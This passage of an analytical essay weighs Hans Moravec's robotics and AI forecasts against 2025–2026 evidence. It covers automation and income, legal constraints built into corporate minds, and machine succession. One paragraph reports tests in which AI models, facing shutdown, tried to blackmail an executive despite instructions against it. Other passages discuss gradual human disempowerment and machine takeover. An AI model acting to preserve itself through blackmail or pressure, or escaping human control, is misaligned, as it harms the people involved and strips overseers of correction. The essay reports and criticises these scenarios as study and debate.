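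Whether robots now have the onboard computers the essay forecast depends on how computing power is measured. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots that went on sale in August 2025, can do up to 2,070 trillion operations per second. That converts directly to about two billion MIPS, two thousand times the essay's figure for this generation. However, these operations are multiplications and additions of four-bit numbers, which can take at most sixteen values, and the figure assumes that half the numbers in the neural network are zeros, which the chip skips. Moravec took his MIPS figures from benchmark programs that also fetch data from memory and do more precise arithmetic. Thor does this kind of work on its 14 ordinary processor cores. If each core completes three instructions per clock cycle, together they reach about 100,000 MIPS, a tenth of the essay's figure.

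The two answers differ by a factor of 20,000. Neural networks work well with low-precision arithmetic, so the higher number is relevant to modern robots, but Moravec's own vision programs could not have run nearly that fast. Anders Sandberg warned in 1998 that MIPS might be of little use for comparing very different kinds of machines.

The same problem affects the most favorable verdict on the hardware forecast. One question in Gwern (2026), *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, a list of interview questions generated with the help of language models, describes his prediction of ten trillion operations per second for about $1,000 by the 2030s as "remarkably accurate". The prediction was too cautious if the operations are graphics-chip arithmetic, since Nvidia sold a card of that speed for $699 in 2017, but a $1,000 computer in 2026 still falls well short if they are ordinary processor instructions.

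Sales give a clearer answer. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) carries the figures of the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, for 2025:

| Type of robot | Units sold in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Consumer robots, mostly for household tasks | Almost 34.2 million |
| Professional service robots | Almost 250,000 |
| Of these, for transport and logistics | 117,500 |
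| Full-size humanoids (taller than 140 cm) | About 7,000 |

The figures cover only a sample of 238 suppliers. Even so, consumer robots outsold full-size humanoids by nearly 5,000 to one. The humanoids are the closest machines on the market to the robot Moravec described, but most of their uses are still specialized and often need a remote human operator. The federation lists handling objects, safety standards, cost and the lack of a strong business case among the obstacles. By either of two accounts, few of the humanoids were doing housework. The federation's release describes them as meant for commercial work beyond research, whereas CNA's *Around 7,000 humanoid robots sold in 2025* (2026) reports that institutions and companies bought most of them to help develop AI models.

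Moravec's guess about where robots would first be used was better. He named factories, warehouses and offices, and transport is now the largest use of professional service robots. Factories have a record 5 million industrial robots in operation, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026), though most are arms that do a narrow range of tasks.

The general-purpose household robot has not yet arrived. Mulgan (2026), in *Robots are questions as well as answers*, saw "a gaping gap" between the promise of robots and their achievements that August, while the press was full of robots sprinting and dancing in Beijing. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, describe humanoids that fetch coffee and make beds in a care home. Before moving, these robots generate possible outcomes and pick the safest plan, much like Moravec's third generation. The scene is an illustration,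 not a forecast, but in November 2026 it still had to be set in the future, in 2036.

### Theorem provers as robot programmers

The essay gives an exact year for one prediction, that by 2025 theorem provers on factory supercomputers would turn goals, such as assembling a robot from a design database, into robot programs. Computing power was not an obstacle, since the fastest machines of 2025 did more than ten thousand times the 100 trillion operations per second that the essay had allotted, even in high-precision arithmetic.

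Robot developers nevertheless took a different approach. Given an instruction to clean a kitchen, π0.5 processes images of the scene, generates the next step as a short phrase such as "pick up the plate", and then produces the arm movements. It does not prove that the steps will lead to a clean kitchen. If the plate slips, it processes new images and generates another step. A theorem prover can guarantee its solution, as Moravec wrote, but only if it starts from "a correct description" of the world. Nobody has such a description of a kitchen, and a plan proved correct from an inaccurate one may still fail.

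A computer program's code is an exact description of it, and machine proof has been very successful in this area. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. Moravec was therefore roughly right about when machines would be strong at formal proof, but wrong about what they would use it for.

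### Reasoning ahead of the robots

AI reasoning is well ahead of the essay's timetable. Moravec expected the reasoning programs of the early 2030s to be "quite superhuman". In July 2026, AFP reported that AI systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had scored 100 percent on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. In November, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) quotes Narayanan as writing that "superhuman AI reasoning is a myth", a claim that has become hard to maintain, at least in mathematics.

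These results support one half of Moravec's argument, that abstract reasoning was the easier problem. Machines now do research mathematics, but a robot that can look after a house is still not on sale. This is hard to reconcile with the view that mathematics is the highest form of intelligence and that housework would be easy to automate after it.

Language models count against the bottom-up route as the fastest way to general intelligence. They can discuss overflowing bathtubs without having learned from a robot's simulator, and they reached this point before robots had passed through the stages that were supposed to lead to it. Moravec also expected programs without bodies to get their understanding of physical things from robots, but knowledge has moved in the other direction. The robot-control model π0.5 gets much of its general knowledge from images and text on the web.

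A defender of Moravec could answer that people with bodies wrote the text and took the pictures, so the models learned from physical experience at second hand. That seems right, and it would explain how a program can contain knowledge about bathtubs. But it doesn't support the timetable, in which robots had to gather this experience themselves. Learning at second hand may also explain why the knowledge helps a robot choose the next step in a kitchen task more than it helps the robot grip things.

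Moravec gave an interview in April 2026 after many years of public silence, and the Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网) retold it in *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026). He said that AI was broadly on the course he had predicted and would not take much longer. He admitted that he had expected advanced AI to consist of modules designed by hand for particular abilities. Geoffrey Hinton worked on neural networks down the corridor from him at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, but Moravec did not take them seriously, and he was astonished when they led to ChatGPT. He also said that his latest robot vacuum cleaner, a Roborock, was the first to do what he had hoped for in the 1980s.

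## Human retirement and machine successors: the case and the objections

### How the money stops, and how it starts again

After the industrial revolution, shorter working hours gradually created jobs for the people whom machines had displaced. Moravec did not think this could continue, because he expected robots to become so cheap and capable that the average working day would have to shrink to almost nothing. He expected people who lost their jobs to turn to services, until nearly everybody worked to amuse somebody else. But many people who buy services today pay for them with wages from farming or manufacturing, and the robots that replaced these workers would not buy services.

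An invented village of 100 households shows the problem. Fifty households work in factories for $20 a day each, and fifty sell services. Every household spends $10 a day on essentials from the factories. The factory households spend their other $10 on services, so each service household earns exactly the $10 it needs. Then robots take the factory jobs of forty households, which start selling services too.

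| Per day | Before robots | Ten workers left | No workers | No workers, with a pension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory wages | $1,000 | $200 | $0 | $0 |
| Pensions from a tax on the factories | $0 | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Income of a service household | $10 | $1.11 | $0 | $10 |
| Factory sales | $1,000 | $200 | $0 | $1,000 |

With ten workers left, ninety households compete for the $100 those workers spend on services. The factories can still make $1,000 worth of goods but sell only $200 worth. Moravec expected prices to fall, which would help for a while. But once the last wages stop, robots fill warehouses with essentials nobody can pay for.

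Moravec called this scenario incomplete, because factories have owners. Suppose five of the households own them and receive the $1,000 as dividends. After buying essentials they have $950 left, and if they spend it all on services, the other 95 households earn $10 each again. The money then circulates as well as it did before the robots, but 95 households depend on pleasing five. He compared this to feudal times, with capital in place of land, and thought a majority with free time and the vote would change the system.

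Moravec considered two ways to give people an income from automated industry. James Albus, head of automation at the US National Bureau of Standards, had suggested giving all citizens stock in trusts that owned automated industries. Moravec dated the idea to the early 1980s, but Albus was already writing on the subject in *The Economics of the Robot Revolution* (Albus, 1975), which *Analog* printed that April. Moravec's other option was for the government to tax robot companies, pay out the money through Social Security, the US state pension, and gradually lower the retirement age "towards birth".

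Moravec did not worry that idleness would make people miserable. He argued that hunter-gatherers in a good location got several days' food from an afternoon of picking berries or fishing. His modern examples were the oil states of the Persian Gulf, where foreign workers do the work that robots would do, and Switzerland, where prosperity has kept the peace between people of different languages and religions. He expected that by about 2050 big cities would thin out and people would regroup in tribes, some of which would meet only in virtual worlds.

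### Work and income so far

Moravec's claims about 2050 and 2100 cannot be checked yet, but he predicted the loss of jobs for the early 2000s. In *Superhumanism*, Charles Platt's 1995 profile for *Wired*, Moravec put European unemployment at around 15 percent and said that "essentially this will never reverse". By 2025 the rate in the European Union was about 6 percent.

In the United States, labor's share of income has fallen since about 2000, the direction Moravec expected. But if robots and software were replacing workers on the scale he forecast, output per hour should also have risen unusually fast. Instead, productivity growth slowed after 2005 and stayed slow through the 2010s, so automation on that scale is unlikely to explain the decline in labor's share in those years.

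In his review of *Robot*, Case agreed with Moravec that most workers might become unemployable within forty years, but disputed which jobs would go first. Moravec pictured the workforce as a triangle, with robots entering at the wide base of low-paid jobs and pushing people upward. Case observed that computers were instead taking the jobs of middle managers and skilled production workers, leaving work that was too complex to automate or paid too little to justify a machine. Language models fit Case's account better than Moravec's, since they are much more useful to employers of programmers than to employers of cleaners.

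Recent proposals for sharing the income resemble those in the essay. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that large companies pay 2.5 percent of their market value each year, in shares, into a fund for all adult citizens, an idea close to Albus's trusts. Anthropic's 2025 list of policy ideas included national funds with stakes in AI companies and taxes on the use of AI. None of these proposals has become US law.

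### Companies that want to obey

Moravec forecast that by the middle of the century, companies would run without people in them. They would pay taxes and compete for human customers, but they could not vote. He expected few qualms about keeping very superior machines "in disenfranchised bondage", because engineers could build robots to enjoy their role, as evolution had done with the worker castes of social insects. The voters' main task would be to protect their pensions.

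Taxes alone could not do this, since companies would leave any tribe that taxed them too heavily. Moravec relied more on the design of the companies' minds. An immensely powerful part of each mind would reason and simulate plans, while a much simpler part would determine what the company wanted by rating possible outcomes as good or bad. Voters would require engineers to build the law into this simpler part, perhaps all of corporate law, along with human rights and weights for resolving conflicts between rules. A company built this way would have no desire to cheat, but it might still interpret the laws in ways nobody intended, so they would need a period of tuning.

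Moravec also planned for failures. "Police" clauses would make law-abiding companies act together against an outlaw, by refusing it services or using force. Antitrust clauses would make companies split up when they grew too large. Other clauses would limit what companies could sell to people, so that a person who wanted to do harm could not buy the means.

Corporate law would not bind people who wanted to become robots themselves. As a compromise, Moravec proposed letting people on Earth improve their health, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up legal standing as a human being, including police protection, the pension, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return, they would get enough money for a comfortable homestead in space and complete freedom there. Voters might let an emigrant leave behind a copy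 whose mind had been altered so that it preferred to stay.

### The Exes and their constitutions

The Exes would also include companies. High taxes on large or dangerous plants would drive research to the asteroids, where a small colony could grow using local materials and sunlight. If the parent company on Earth then failed, its research division would carry on alone. Its built-in laws would rarely apply, and they would matter less each time the division redesigned itself.

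Moravec expected an ecology of such beings from 2100 onward, in which they would trade inventions, merge, divide and absorb one another. He thought open warfare would be rare because, as he told Platt, fighting wastes energy and "a third entity can eat the pieces".

An Ex that can change anything about itself needs some way of remaining the same individual. Moravec suggested that it would have a constitution of basic principles that it rarely altered, while it constantly revised the rest of its design. Even a superintelligence could not foresee all the results of changing its most basic habits, so it would leave alone what had worked. Occasionally an Ex would change its constitution slightly or adopt part of another's. Exes with better constitutions would become more common, so their moral code would evolve by natural selection.

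Moravec expected this process to favor decency. A person can maintain relationships with about two hundred people, but an Ex could remember its dealings with billions of others, so cheats would find few partners. The argument works for parties that have something to offer each other, but people on Earth would have much less protection, because the Exes would not need their labor or ideas.

### Why Moravec welcomed succession

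In his synopsis of *Robot*, Moravec called the machines "ourselves in more potent form" and wrote that people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He considered them humanity's children and thought parents should be glad when their children surpass them.

Moravec gave Platt several other reasons. He said that sooner or later a comet, a disease or a change in the Sun would destroy anything that could not rebuild itself from the ground up. He was also bored by the prospect of "more millennia of the same old human soap opera". He expected the machines to take an interest in their origins and re-create their human ancestors in simulation. In any case, he believed nobody could stop the process, and likened people such as himself to "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder".

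Machine successors could be unstoppable without being good. The danger from comets is a reason to settle space, but people could do that without handing over the future to machines. The case therefore depends mostly on the comparison with children, which requires that the machines inherit something people value.

### Whether voters could stay in control

Platt objected that the police clauses were a second set of rules to deal with robots that had broken the first set, and that the system still seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people made the system, and he expected writing the corporate laws to occupy the best minds of the 21st century.

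The essay itself describes a harder problem. Companies competing for customers would build ever more accurate models of human psychology and steer people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". Those customers are also the voters who set the taxes and write the laws. A company's advertising could make people a little less interested in corporate tax without cheating anyone, and competitors would copy whatever worked unless voters had thought to forbid it.

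Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a general argument of this kind in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and cooperate. As AI takes over these functions, that need disappears, and people lose influence even if no machine rebels. Losing influence in one area also weakens it in others, since wealth from AI can buy influence over the laws meant to restrain it. They warn that a state that gets most of its revenue from AI has less reason to represent its citizens than one that taxes their wages.

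Moravec's pension state would be in this position. Saudi Arabia, one of his Gulf examples, has shared out oil income for decades without national elections. This is some evidence that people with little power can live well on income they did not earn, but not that they can control the payments, as Moravec's voters must. The Saudi government has also always needed human soldiers and police, while a government with robots would not need them.

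Moravec's best answer is that people would not need bargaining power over companies designed to want to obey the law. That would meet much of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, provided that engineers can build such companies and that the companies do not end up choosing the laws by influencing voters.

### Whether laws can be built into motives

Internalized laws require a part of the machine that holds its motives and that an engineer can read and adjust. Neural networks have no obvious part of this kind. A language model's tendencies depend on billions of numbers that training has adjusted together. According to Huxiu's (虎嗅网) retelling of his April 2026 interview, Moravec had once assumed that people would decide every detail of the machines' motives and code it in. He now thought that this would not work very well, judging by how neural networks already got around restrictions.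 His view comes close to a "no" to one of the questions Gwern had drafted for the interview, which was whether internalized law still looked plausible as a way of aligning AI.

Developers write rules for their models in ordinary language and then train the models to follow them. OpenAI first published its rules, the Model Spec, in May 2024. Anthropic calls its document for Claude a constitution, which was Moravec's word for the principles of the Exes. Moravec imagined something closer to a legal code, which engineers would install directly.

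Anthropic's tests for *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) showed that a model can state a rule and still break it. Anthropic gave models from several developers access to the email of fictional companies. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Many of the models tried to blackmail him. Direct instructions against such behavior made blackmail rarer but did not stop it, and some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then attempted it anyway. The scenario was artificial and nobody was harmed, but Moravec's scheme was supposed to prevent this kind of failure, in which a machine can state the law but isn't motivated to obey it.

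The police clauses might not help, because they depend on a law-abiding majority. If many companies ran on copies of the same model, a flaw in one would probably be in all of them. Moravec hoped that antitrust clauses would keep the companies diverse, but splitting a company in two doesn't give the halves different motives.

Moravec could reply that this is the period of tuning he had asked for. The reply has some merit, since developers can work on the failures that such tests reveal. But people have to notice a failure before they can correct it, and Moravec did not explain how voters would recognize one in a company that understood them better than they understood it.

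### Whether succession is good

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, considered *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, according to Platt. In an interview with Bernhard Pörksen in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, Weizenbaum explained that he objected to the idea that a human being is only an information-processing machine, because it makes the end of humanity seem bearable. He saw little point in debating whether such machines were feasible. He had fled Nazi Germany as a boy, and he pointed out that the perpetrators of the century's worst crimes had denied their victims' humanity. When Pörksen replied that people are not helpless against a metaphor, Weizenbaum recalled the crowds that had cheered for Hitler.

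In 2026 Moravec recalled debating Weizenbaum before a German audience that clearly sided with Weizenbaum. Weizenbaum had called the plan genocide against biological humans, and Moravec had thought that no species lasts forever. This is true, but no person lasts forever either, and that doesn't excuse killing anyone. The essay contains a better reply, which is that people on Earth keep their pensions and their protection, and only volunteers become Exes.

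Moravec did not expect this arrangement to hold. In *Robot* he wrote that the genteel life of Earth "cannot last forever" and that something in the growing Ex ecology would eventually "come back to bite". He told Platt that the takeover would be "swift and painless". Fehlinger posted his extracts from *Robot* to the Extropians' mailing list in January 2001 in answer to Samantha Atkins, who had doubted that Exes would lie in wait for newcomers from Earth. That evening, Atkins (2001) replied in *Re: Disquieting transhumanism* that none of the quotations showed Exes doing so. She wrote that the quotations described possible niches and left room for contracts, and that people throughout history had stripped others of their assets but had usually stopped short of killing them. She was right that Moravec describes no ambush, but he did write that latecomers might routinely be eaten, which is worse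 than losing their assets.

Reviewing *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in February 1990, Roger Penrose asked whether anyone would be there to enjoy the future. He called the passage on moving a mind into a computer one of the "more horrific" in the book. The patient might notice no change at any step while awareness slowly faded away. Penrose believed that computers would never truly understand anything, but he was more worried by a view he associated with the philosopher John Searle, that a computer might match everything a brain does without being conscious. If that were right and people gave up their authority and their bodies, "insentient robots" would rule the planet. In Platt's account, Moravec replied by asking how anyone could prove that a robot isn't conscious if it seems conscious and says it is, but most people would want more assurance than that before handing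 over the future.

In April 2000 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held a symposium at Stanford on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. Penrose's worry got little attention there. Mike Linksvayer (2000) noted on the Extropians' list that Hofstadter had invited nobody who believed that intelligence requires a biological brain. The main dissenter was Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems, who feared machines that copied and modified themselves without values to guide them. Moravec replied that societies develop defenses against new threats, much as organisms evolved immune systems. According to an attendee's report, The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil mocked Joy with a spoof press release but conceded before the end that developing everything at full speed was probably naive.

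Kevin Kelly of *Wired* liked the comparison with children but not the idea of replacement. In The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, he argued that new species usually fit in among the old ones, and that most extinctions have other causes, such as comets or a changing climate. He concluded that people should raise robots as they raise teenagers, by teaching them values before letting them go. His ecological argument is reassuring if machines and people need different resources. But Moravec's Exes compete for matter and energy, and Earth has plenty of both.

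Some people who build AI now support the idea of succession. In *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (2026), Laura Spinney describes a Silicon Valley dinner at which the host congratulated his guests on belonging to the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically. The computer scientist and Turing Award winner Richard Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that succession was inevitable, and that people could choose to be proud of the machines as their offspring or horrified by them. Daniel Faggella, who organized a symposium on the subject in San Francisco that June, would accept only a "worthy successor". He requires it to be conscious, a condition that takes account of Penrose's worry.

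In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject succession by anything like present AI. They argue that developers grow these systems instead of designing them, so a superintelligence would end up with goals nobody chose and would probably fill the universe with things people would not find worthwhile. If they are right, the comparison with children fails, because the machines would not inherit what their makers cared about. Moravec had expected the machines to inherit their makers' values because people would write the machines' motives. By 2026 he no longer believed people could do this, but he still thought humanity would have to make way for the machines.
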